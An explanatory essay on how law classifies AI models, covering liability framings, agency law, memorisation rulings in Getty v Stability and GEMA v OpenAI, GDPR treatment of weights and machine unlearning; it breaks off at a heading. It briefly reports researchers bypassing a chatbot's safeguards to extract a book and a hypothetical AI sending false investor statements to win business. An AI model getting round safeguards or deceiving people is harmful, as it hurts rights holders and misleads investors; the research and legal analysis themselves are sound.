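# Whether law and policy should treat AI models as stored data, tools or agents

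## What does it mean to treat a model as data, a tool or an agent?

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them. Companies sell software built around models, and some of that software now plans and carries out tasks with little human direction. Lawyers have no single category that covers both the models and the software. Courts may treat a model as stored data in a copyright dispute and software containing the same model as a product in an injury case. When software places an order that nobody wanted or breaks into a computer, judges have to decide whose act that was.

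A framing is the legal treatment of a model as one kind of thing. Under the data framing, that treatment depends on what the model stores. Under the tool framing, the system is an instrument or a product, and only the people and companies behind it answer for what it does. Under the agent framing, lawmakers write rules for the system's own conduct or judge that conduct by standards made for people, even if a human or a company still pays.

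English law starts by treating AI as a tool. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding statement on liability for harm from AI. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality, so responsibility must fall on people and companies, and it concludes that existing English law is generally adequate. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing fault in AI systems, likewise states that AI is currently property, with no rights or duties.

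### One shop, three layers

The owner of a kitchenware shop might use an AI purchasing assistant. Its lowest layer is a file of numbers, called weights, stored on a disk, probably in a data centre. The developer produces this file by training the model. A program starts with arbitrary numbers, gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the real continuation, and adjusts the numbers so that the error would have been slightly smaller. It repeats this over so much text that a person reading day and night would need thousands of years to get through it, according to *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales. Older software mostly followed rules that programmers wrote, but nobody writes the rules in the weights, which is a large part of why even developers struggle to explain a particular output.

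The vendor turns the file into software that customers can use. It may first fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, such as purchase orders. It then adds a screen to type into, standing instructions and safeguards. The model and these additions together make up an AI system, which is what the shop licenses.

The top layer exists only while the software runs. The owner types an instruction to keep the business stocked until January and spend no more than £5,000 a month. The surrounding program sends the model that instruction and the week's sales figures, and the model outputs a request to look up a supplier's prices. The program does the look-up, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. After several rounds the model outputs an order for 200 kettles, which the program submits. A memory file lets the process resume the next morning.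 Engineers call the surrounding software "scaffolding", as does Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for AI agents. In an ordinary set-up like this one, the weights never change. The same file might be helping a student with an essay at the same time, because its role depends on the instructions, memory and tools it is given.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with little human direction. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Deven Desai and the computer scientist Mark Riedl give the example of holiday planning, where earlier chatbots suggest an itinerary and an agent books it. Interface treats the difference as one of degree, which depends on how vague a goal the system can work from, how much its actions can affect, and how well it adjusts when circumstances change. The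 *International AI Safety Report 2026* records substantial progress towards agents that reliably complete longer tasks with less oversight.

| Layer | In the shop | Law that most often applies | Typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on a disk | The developer's file | Copyright, data protection | Does the file hold protected text or personal data? |
| Software on offer | The service the shop licenses | Product liability, consumer law, safety regulation | Was it defective, and what did the vendor promise? |
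| Running process | The assistant ordering 200 kettles | Contract, tort, criminal law | Whose act was the order, and who pays if it does harm? |

The layers are facts about the technology and correspond only roughly to the framings, which lawyers choose. An English court following the Taskforce, for example, would apply the tool framing to the running process as well.

### Three meanings of "agent"

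Much of the confusion in this field comes from the word "agent". In computer science, an agent is a system that can plan and act independently, runs without step-by-step control and works towards a goal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists these three properties and distinguishes this technical sense from the legal ones. The purchasing assistant easily meets the technical definition.

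In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent can bind the principal. If the shop's human buyer signs for 200 kettles, the shop owes the money. The extent of that power depends on the agent's authority, which is often partly unspoken. In an example from Desai and Riedl, a boss tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone. The assistant chooses a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. That choice probably falls within the assistant's authority, because a reasonable person could have understood the instruction to cover it.

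A legal person is a human or an entity that can hold rights, owe duties, sue and be sued. Companies and children are legal persons. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, the agency-law scholar Deborah DeMott notes that a child can even bind an adult principal to a contract that children could not make for themselves. But the principal and the agent must both be persons, and a computer program is not one. Writing around 2006, DeMott classed "electronic agents" with typewriters, calculators and fax machines. The term comes from American legislation, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, whose official commentary describes such an agent as a machine and a tool.

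The typewriter comparison suited programs that traded within limits their programmers had set. Desai and Riedl, who also reject treating software as a legal agent, point out that the responses of a system built on a language model are not limited in this way. But DeMott's conclusion rests on software not being a person, so it still applies to more capable software unless a court or legislature changes who counts as a person, as a few scholars want. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar result by arguing that a language model cannot consent to act for anyone, so no true agency arises. A court would probably still treat the system as its deployer's instrument and hold the deployer to what it did.

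Legal uncertainty about AI agents matters commercially. Blycha and colleagues report that in November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic warned prospective shareholders, in the filing for its share offering, that it is unclear when an AI agent's actions create binding obligations for its user or for the business deploying it.

### Who answers for the kettles

Suppose the 200 kettles came from a seller with no safety certificate, and one of them sets fire to a customer's kitchen.

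Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The customer could argue that a careful shop would have checked where its assistant was buying. But the doctrine can leave a victim without compensation. In a hypothetical from the Law Commission, a thoroughly tested household robot injures an infant, and nobody can find out why. Such an injury is foreseeable even if it is very unlikely. But if the companies involved took every reasonable precaution, none of them breached a duty of care.

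Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. If a defective kettle starts a fire, its maker must pay for the damage however well it runs its factory. European countries, including the UK, introduced this kind of liability for products from the 1980s, partly because makers had become so remote from the people using their goods.

Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong because of one's relationship to the wrongdoer, usually as their employer. If the shop's human buyer carelessly approves the uncertified kettles, the shop is liable for the buyer's carelessness. If the assistant orders them with no human involved, nobody is vicariously liable, because an AI tool is not a person, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in its account of the Taskforce's statement. That does not always help the tool's owner. An employer can escape vicarious liability by showing that the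 employee was on a "frolic", a private venture outside the job, but DeMott denies the owner of a malfunctioning program this excuse because the program is only an instrument.

Most offences require criminal intent, a guilty state of mind such as knowledge or intention. The Law Commission imagines a company that leaves all its messages to investors to an AI system. The system sends false statements because they win more business, and no employee reads them. English law makes it an offence to mislead investors knowingly or recklessly. But convicting a company generally depends on attribution, the legal step that makes a particular human's act and state of mind count as the company's, and in this case no human knew the statements were false. Prosecutors would have to prove recklessness by showing that someone saw the risk of false statements and unreasonably took it, which may be hard if the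 system had behaved well in testing.

### Why the label depends on the question

None of these doctrines requires a general theory of what AI is. A judge in a copyright case needs to know whether somebody copied protected work, so the contents of the model file matter (whether weights contain copies is disputed). In an injury case, the judge needs to know whether a company put something unsafe on the market, and the file's contents may not matter. The same model can be data in the first case and part of a product in the second without contradiction. The law has long treated ships differently for different purposes. DeMott observes that maritime courts can sometimes hold a ship itself liable, yet in agency law a ship cannot appoint the lawyer who defends it.

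The choice of label still has legal consequences. In Northeastern University's *As AI systems become more complex*, the legal scholar Patricia Williams points out that calling a chatbot a service allows the use of civil rights and fairness laws, which apply quite differently to a product that merely broke.

Lawyers have long used analogies to settle such choices. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, collects the main candidates: products, pets and wild animals, slaves, children, "electronic persons", employees and corporations. Each implies a liability rule. If AI is like a toaster, for example, product liability applies, but if it is like an employee, the employer pays. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes the newest animal version, a scheme by three Harvard researchers that sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can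 be held to account for them. The categories range from Pomeranians, at the mild end, to ownerless wolves. The purchasing assistant would be a Pomeranian because its risks are modest and its owner is obvious.

The same analogy can be used to support opposite conclusions. Scholars cite Roman slavery to show both that masters paid for their slaves' wrongs and that they mostly did not, perhaps because Roman law often let a master choose between paying and handing over the slave. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1926 that metaphors in law start "as devices to liberate thought" but "end often by enslaving it". Lior accepts the danger and replies that picking an analogy is a policy decision about who should bear the loss. Lior makes that decision by likening AI to an employee so that the human in charge is strictly liable, but insists throughout that AI is an instrument with no duties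 of its own. A writer who calls software an "agent" may therefore want much the same outcome as one who calls it a tool.

### Three questions for every framing

The labels are easier to compare by what they would require in practice. One requirement is oversight, which covers who has to watch a system that is pursuing a goal and who can stop it. In the shop, the owner set the goal and the budget, the vendor wrote the standing instructions, and the developer shaped the model's tendencies in training. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that AI agents' conduct will either comply with the law or break it, whatever lawyers call them. Somebody therefore has to be able to catch an unlawful order before it goes out. Punishment afterwards is a poor substitute, because developers do not systematically retrain models on the legal consequences of the models' actions, and Blycha and colleagues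 find no demonstrated effect of a sanction on an agent's next act.

Liability for a system's autonomous acts could fall on several parties, including the firm that prepared the training data, the model's developer, the software vendor and the shop. Interface would base liability on control, using a five-level scale. At the lower levels, the user supervises closely and carries most of the liability. At the highest, the system decides and acts almost alone, and more of the liability moves to developers and providers. The Taskforce's statement takes a similar position on English law: according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes in autonomous mode. The shop would therefore carry most of the liability for an assistant that asks before every order, but some would shift to developers and providers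 if the assistant only reported at the end of the month.

The remaining question is what must be open to audit, and to whom. Blycha and colleagues want the law to be able to establish six things about every act of an AI agent: the legal person it acted for, that person's authority, that person's capacity, the rights and obligations that follow, whether anyone can enforce them, and who is liable for any loss. The weights contain few of those answers. An expert with a copy of the weights could run the model again, but only the instructions, the memory file and a log of the assistant's actions would show what information it had when it chose the kettles. An author who suspects that the model retains a novel would ask for the training data and the weights, and would have little use for the log.

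## Do a model's weights contain copies of the training data?

Two courts disagreed on this question in November 2025. On 4 November, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled in the High Court case *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025) that an image generator's weights were not a copy of the photographs it was trained on. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court ruled that the weights of two OpenAI models contained nine German song lyrics. Until then, lawyers had mostly argued about the copies developers make while collecting training data, or about the models' outputs. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) points out that courts and litigants had paid little attention to the model itself, and adds that the answer to this question may determine whether many language models are legal at all. If the weights are a copy, a company may need permission to host or distribute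 the model, even if nobody prompts it for the protected text.

### How researchers measure memorisation

A model has memorised a piece of training text if it retains the text closely enough for someone to get it out again. Researchers check for this by looking at the model's predictions. They can't find a memorised song by searching the weights file, because no part of the file spells out the lyrics.

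A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For any run of tokens, it gives every possible next token a probability. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated as if all the earlier ones had come out correctly. For a passage of 50 tokens, small differences in confidence become very large ones:

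| Probability of each correct token | Probability of the whole passage | Average number of attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60% | fewer than 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.90⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% | about 194 |
| 0.50 | 0.50⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 10¹⁵ | about 10¹⁵ |

A model that guessed well but had not memorised a long passage might give each correct word a 50% chance, and would almost never reproduce the whole passage. Long verbatim output is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, unless the text is very predictable (such as the numbers from one to fifty) or the prompt supplied it.

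The middle row is harder for lawyers because how often the passage appears depends partly on a setting outside the weights. At 0.90 per token, it appears in about one of 194 attempts, or 0.5%, if the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. But the operator can set the software always to pick the most probable token, and a token with a probability of 0.90 is always the most probable one. The same weights would then produce the passage every time. GEMA, the German music-licensing society that sued OpenAI, argued in Munich that a finished model always gives the same probabilities for the same input, and that the randomness comes from a later step, which OpenAI designed and could switch off.

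Cooper and other colleagues applied the calculation to books in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025). They tested 13 models whose weights anyone can download, using Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers had used for training. They gave a model 50 tokens of a book, calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50, then moved a little further along and repeated this. Even the largest models had memorised little of most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave the correct continuation a probability above one half for 42% of the first Harry Potter book. The amount that counts as a copy depends on the cut-off the researcher chooses, and with a lower one nearly the whole book counted as memorised.

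Commercial chatbots have safeguards meant to stop such output. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), by a group that again included Cooper, tested whether books could still be extracted from four of them. After bypassing the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the group recovered about 96% of the same Harry Potter book almost word for word. They recovered about 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and the results vary too much between models and books to generalize to newer ones.

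### Getty: a file that never held the photographs

Getty Images, a photo agency, alleged that Stability AI had used millions of pictures from its website to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, Getty had to abandon its most obvious claim, which was over copying the pictures for training, because it accepted by trial that there was no evidence of training in the UK.

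The remaining claim was secondary infringement, which covers people who deal in infringing copies, even if someone else made them. Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* sets out the test in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Section 22 forbids importing an "article" into the UK if the importer knows, or has reason to believe, that it is an "infringing copy". Section 23 covers possessing or dealing in such a copy. Under section 27(3), an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

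Getty relied on that last rule. It argued that Stability would have infringed copyright if it had made the weights in Britain, so the weights were an infringing copy when they arrived there. Because this argument depended on how Stability had made the weights, it did not require them to still contain the photographs.

Stability made two arguments, which Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability AI* summarises. The first was that a model is not an "article" because it is not tangible. The judge rejected this, so in English law a file of weights can be an article. The second was that the weights were not a copy, because the photographs were not present in the model and nobody could reproduce them from it. Stability won on this point. According to Adde's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026), the evidence showed that the weights had never contained or stored an infringing copy of Getty's works.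 By the same logic, a cookbook is not a copy of other cookbooks just because its author illegally photocopied them during the research.

Getty did win a small part of its trade mark claim, because early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with something like Getty's watermark. The two findings are compatible because the watermark appears on a huge number of photographs, and researchers suspect that repetition is a main cause of memorisation.

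The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement. According to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, the judge had the order state that the court never decided the withdrawn claim about training. The appeal, covered in Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, went to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, and no decision had been reported by early December. Even if Getty wins, the appeal will not decide whether training a model in the UK infringes copyright.

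### GEMA: nine songs and a riddle

GEMA had much better evidence. It sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data. GEMA's lawyers simply asked ChatGPT for the words of each song, then for the chorus and the verses. They used GPT-4 and some custom assistants built on GPT-4o, with web search switched off. Some of ChatGPT's output was exact and some was slightly altered, but all nine songs were clearly recognisable.

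OpenAI replied that GEMA had provoked these answers. To demonstrate this, it gave the chatbot a riddle with 13 tasks, such as naming another way to say "without breath" and working out six times six, and asked it to join the answers. In the output, two lines of "Atemlos" alternated with two from another of the songs, "36 Grad". The court accepted that users can provoke output in this way but thought the riddle helped GEMA's case, because its clues supplied almost every word, whereas GEMA had supplied little more than titles. GEMA's custom assistants had an instruction describing them as experts who knew all lyrics, but it contained no lyrics. The songs were also too long and complex for chance to explain the match.

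German law defines a reproduction broadly, as any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. The underlying EU directive covers reproduction "by any means and in any form". The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights because they could be reproduced from those weights, and that a chatbot and a screen made them perceptible.

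OpenAI objected that nobody could point to a separate record of any song inside the model. The court replied that an MP3 file counts as a copy of the music even though it discards part of the sound, and that a progressive JPEG scatters the information about a picture across the file. The court therefore saw no need to decide how memorisation works in detail, or whether "storing" is the right word for it.

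OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns in them. The court treated assembling the training data, training the model and using it as separate stages. It agreed that the exception applies to AI training and permits the copies that a developer makes while assembling the data. But in the court's view, the exception does not protect a copy that stays in the model, because that copy does more than prepare for an analysis. Under this reasoning, a developer can lawfully collect a song for training and still infringe copyright if a copy of the song stays in the model.

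The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. OpenAI must also disclose what it earned from the lyrics and pay damages (Meese 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). German scholars are divided over the ruling. Hofmann finds it convincing at its core, but Peukert objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work (both cited in Förster's 2026 lecture slides on the case). The judgment is not final, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

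### How much of the conflict is about evidence

Much of the difference between the English and Munich rulings comes from the evidence. Stability argued that nobody could reproduce Getty's photographs from its model, and the English judge accepted this. OpenAI could not have argued the same about the lyrics, because its chatbot had displayed them. The Munich court inferred memorisation from those outputs and would have had little to go on if they had not been recognisable. An English judge shown GEMA's screenshots would have found it much harder to say that the weights had never stored the works.

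Where the models were trained and run also affected the claims. Getty could not show that any training took place in the UK, so it had to rely on rules about imported articles. GEMA could sue directly over reproduction in the models, which OpenAI ran on servers in several European countries, including Germany.

Courts also differ on what counts as a copy, and better evidence would not settle that. For the Munich court, it is enough that the work can be recovered, however the model encodes it. The English judgment puts more weight on what the file holds. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on an intellectual property blog, suggests that courts may be treating the technical form of the representation as decisive. It proposes instead that a copy exists only if someone can perceive it through normal use of the medium. GEMA would probably still win under that rule, because asking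 a chatbot for song lyrics is normal use. But a passage that only an engineer with full access to the weights could extract would not be a copy. The Munich court disagreed on this point, saying that a need for special knowledge, or even full access to the parameters, does not rule out a reproduction. The choice of rule affects the legal significance of the extraction studies, because many of the passages they count would never appear in ordinary use.

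### Are learned patterns a copy?

Cooper and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann argue in *The Files are in the Computer* (2025) that models can contain copies of their training data. They reason that if a short prompt produces a long, nearly exact passage from a book, the passage must have been in the model, because it wasn't in the prompt. American copyright law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed" and from which it can be perceived or reproduced, even if that takes a machine. In their view, a model that has memorised a book meets this definition, and the output is evidence of a copy that already existed.

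AI companies reply that weights hold statistical patterns. In Munich, OpenAI argued that its models reflect relationships between words learned from the training data as a whole. At a hearing in March 2026, Google's lawyers told the EU's Court of Justice that its Gemini chatbot does not store or reproduce protected news articles (Preiss, 2026). Some independent lawyers are also uneasy about calling these patterns copies. TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*, a blog post prompted by that hearing, argues that doing so would be technically inaccurate and warns that courts could then treat any later use of a model as an extension of its training.

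The reply works for most training data. A model trained on thousands of detective stories has learned how they tend to go, and nobody can get a particular one back out. The reply works badly for "Atemlos", because a set of patterns specific enough to produce one song from its title encodes that song, much as an MP3 file encodes music in numbers that look nothing like sound. The warning about later use is also weaker if courts decide the matter one work at a time, as the Munich court did. Its order covers nine lyrics, not the rest of the model. The difficult cases are passages like the one in the middle row of the table, and neither the English nor the Munich judgment sets a numerical threshold at which patterns become a copy.

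### The EU's first case may not settle it

The Munich court decided not to refer its questions to the Court of Justice. It said a Hungarian case already before that court, *Like Company v Google*, would clarify them, but that now looks less likely.

Like Company runs news sites about Lake Balaton, and its main example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. When a user asked Gemini to summarise the article, the answer described a special 25-metre pool that the article had never mentioned (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). Like Company relies on an EU right, separate from copyright, that protects press publishers against certain online uses of their work. It does not claim copyright in its articles. Gemini can also retrieve web pages while it answers, so the text in dispute may never have been in the weights. GEMA's lawyers had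 switched off web search to rule out that possibility.

On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, recommended that the Court declare the questions about training inadmissible. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) places them under the heading "the hypothetical part". The Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (CJEU, 2026), gives as reasons that there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

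Szpunar discusses them anyway, but warns that some of these views are provisional. He treats training on protected works as involving acts of reproduction. He then considers "the trained model in itself" separately from training and the stages before it, as the Munich court did. According to the press release, his general view is that the text and data mining exception permits training. The press release contains no conclusion on whether finished weights are a copy, so this view does not necessarily contradict the Munich ruling, in which the court also allowed the exception to cover training but not a work that remains in the model.

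The actual dispute concerns answers based on retrieved articles. Szpunar thinks such an answer can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot got round a barrier such as a paywall, or if the answer follows the article's wording so closely that the user no longer needs to read the original. Repeating the facts is allowed. Rijo notes that the dolphin summary does not appear to meet this test for infringement.

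The opinion does not bind the Court, whose judges have only begun to deliberate. If they follow Szpunar on admissibility, they will not decide the status of weights, and the appeal against the Munich judgment will probably go ahead without their guidance.

### American courts have not reached the question

More than a hundred lawsuits in the United States allege that generative AI infringes copyright, but Lemley and Cooper find that no American court has yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it memorised. The best-known rulings, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, both from 2025, are about the copies the companies made to train their models. Anthropic and Meta admitted making those copies and defended them as fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

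In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that the models had retained compressed copies of the plaintiffs' books, and still found the training to be fair use. Neither side can therefore cite the case as a finding about what the weights contain. In *Kadrey*, the court rejected a claim that the model itself was a derivative work, meaning a new work based on an existing one. Meta's tests, which were designed to make its Llama models repeat the plaintiffs' books, had produced no more than about 50 words from any of them. The later finding about Harry Potter also involved a Llama model, but a far more widely copied book. A court considering that book might have had to decide whether the weights contained a copy of it.

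Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will apply a functional test, treating a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They consider this the most likely reading of current law but an unsatisfying policy. (Lemley previously represented the defendants in both cases.) Under this test, GPT-4 would contain a copy of "Atemlos", but models would not contain copies of most books they were trained on. The test is less clear for a chatbot with good safeguards. A filter that blocks song lyrics makes extraction hard for an ordinary user but does not change the weights, and anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without the filter. A court would have to decide whether to test the model or the system that the company sells.

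## What duties follow if a model is treated as data?

In copyright and several other areas of law, a developer's duties depend on what its model's weights contain, how it made them or where it keeps them. Privacy law may let people demand that a company erase what a model holds about them. American regulators have made companies destroy models built on data the companies had no right to use. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training material, and the United States has tried to require licenses for exporting weights.

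### Does a model hold personal data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In the discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, a German regional regulator, argues that a language model stores no such information.

The argument starts from how a model splits text into tokens. The German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") becomes pieces such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model's weights reflect how often "Mü" is followed in a given context by "ller" compared with "he", which would make "Mühe", the German word for effort. The Commissioner considers this a fact about the German language. The EU's Court of Justice has found personal data in exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, but those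 point to a particular person.

Researchers have nonetheless extracted personal details from models. The Hamburg Commissioner replies that, under EU case law, a person counts as identifiable only if someone can identify them lawfully and without disproportionate effort. Nasr and colleagues, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), spent only about $200 on queries, but the Commissioner points out that this figure excludes their expertise and the work of checking the results against nine terabytes of text.

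The token argument fails because it would also exclude a doctor's note, which is plainly personal data even though its individual letters do not relate to anybody. The argument about effort is stronger, but the effort depends on the person. GEMA's lawyers got song lyrics out of ChatGPT just by asking, and the web repeats the details of a celebrity's life about as often as a hit song's lyrics, so those details may be similarly easy to extract. Details about somebody whom the training data mentions once are much harder to extract.

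The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different view that December. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), although a model usually contains no separate records, personal data may remain "absorbed" in its parameters, and information can relate to a person even in a form only a machine can read. Regulators therefore have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous and so outside the GDPR.

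A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data went into it, the likelihood of extracting that person's data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anybody else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. These include direct access to the model, so a filter on the chatbot is not enough. Some models can never count as anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it.

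Under this test, a model can lose its anonymity even if its weights stay the same. It might pass while the weights sit on a secure server and fail once the developer publishes them or someone invents a better extraction method. The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so regulators face the same problem as courts in copyright cases. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* counts 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the opinion, and predicts that national regulators will diverge.

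### Access, erasure and unlawful training

| Question | Hamburg Commissioner | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| Does the GDPR cover a model file on a server? | No | Yes, unless the model is anonymous |
| What can people ask to see, correct or erase? | Inputs and outputs | Also data in the model, if it holds any |
| Does unlawful training affect later use? | No | It may, unless the model is anonymous |

A request for access to the personal data in a model's weights would be hard to answer, because the company could only question the model and report its output, some of which may be made up. The EDPB counts inaccurate information about a person as personal data too, so the problem remains even when the output is false.

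The duty to erase has more force. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase the offending part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the regulator can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. It may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. Developers cannot simply plead that erasure is too hard. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* reports that an EDPB task force on ChatGPT concluded in May 2024 that technical impossibility does not justify breaking the GDPR.

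Unlawful training can also affect companies that had no part in it. Suppose the vendor of the kitchenware shop's assistant runs a model whose developer trained it on some personal data without a legal basis. In the Hamburg Commissioner's view, only the developer has broken the law. The EDPB's view is that if the model still holds personal data, the vendor should have checked where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had already found a violation. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the EDPB would hold that the GDPR does not apply to running it and that the developer's violation does not affect its later use.

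California's legislature sided with the view that models can hold personal information. AB 1008, a 2024 amendment to the state's privacy act, includes AI systems capable of outputting personal information among the formats in which it can exist. Bloomberg Tax reports that the Hamburg paper dismayed the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

### The EU may change the rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Its preamble states that personal data "may in some instances be retained" in a model, as Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda* notes. The Hamburg Commissioner had denied this.

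The proposal would still move the law towards Hamburg's practical result for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any they found. But removal may take disproportionate effort. The Commission's example, which Pinsent Masons quotes, is memorised data that a developer could remove only by re-engineering the model. In such cases the data could stay in the weights, but the developer would have to stop the model from using them in outputs or disclosing them to others, as Data Protection Report explains.

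EU governments agreed their own version in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. It keeps a similar rule for sensitive data and would let companies process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", which does not require consent. The Council had deleted this provision from a draft in May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

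Commentators disagree about how much the provision would change. The Austrian privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls it "digital expropriation" and reads it as assuming that the company's interest prevails. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that many developers already rely on legitimate interest and would still have to weigh it against the interests of the people concerned. People would also keep their right to object.

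White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council's version leaves the definition of personal data unchanged, so regulators would still have to decide when a model's weights meet it. None of this is law yet, and negotiations can start only after the European Parliament settles its position, which Cornelißen expects in February 2027.

### Orders to destroy a model

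The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Since 2019, it has sometimes required companies to destroy algorithms as well as the data used to build them.

The FTC's case against Everalbum shows how such an order works. Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc.* (2021), the company told users it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they chose it, but the feature was on by default for most users, and for a time they could not turn it off. Everalbum also extracted millions of faces from users' photos, combined them with public datasets and used the result to develop face recognition software, including a service it sold to businesses. It had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but it kept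 them.

The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the numerical descriptions of faces it had derived from the pictures of users who had not consented. It also had 90 days to destroy any model or algorithm it had developed, even partly, with users' biometric information, and to confirm this under oath. Everalbum paid no fine, so losing its models was probably the heaviest part of the penalty.

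The FTC's order relied on Everalbum's use of people's faces to make the weights, so the FTC did not have to show that any face was still in them. The order therefore avoided the question of whether a model contains personal data, on which Hamburg and the EDPB disagree. Its reasoning resembles Getty's unsuccessful argument in London that a model can be unlawful because of how it was made, whatever it now contains.

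In 2022 the FTC obtained a similar order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose weight-loss app had collected data from young children without their parents' consent. Models like these served one purpose and were fairly cheap to replace. Destroying a general-purpose language model because of one bad dataset would cost its developer far more and affect every business that had built on it.

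### Why removing one item is hard

A company can delete one customer's row from a database, but a model has no such rows, and the weights that help it reproduce one passage also help it handle others. The Hamburg Commissioner doubts that anyone can adjust particular parameters without risking the whole model, and cites an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers amplified a model's internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. The chatbot then brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

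The reliable way to delete an item from a model is to train the model again without it. Bourtoule and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning* (2021), proposed a way to reduce the retraining. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. With 20 equal parts, deleting one item means retraining on a twentieth of the data. But each small model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, a serious drawback for language models because much of their ability comes from training on enormous amounts of text.

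Most other methods train the finished model a little further so that it stops producing the unwanted text, but this may only hide the text. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested models that had supposedly forgotten certain material. With methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, about 21% of the material remained. When they stored the weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory, the share rose to 83%. A company could therefore truthfully report that its chatbot no longer reveals somebody's address, even though anyone with a copy of the weights could still recover it. That model might not be anonymous under the EDPB's test, though the company might have done enough under the Omnibus proposal.

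### A public summary of training content

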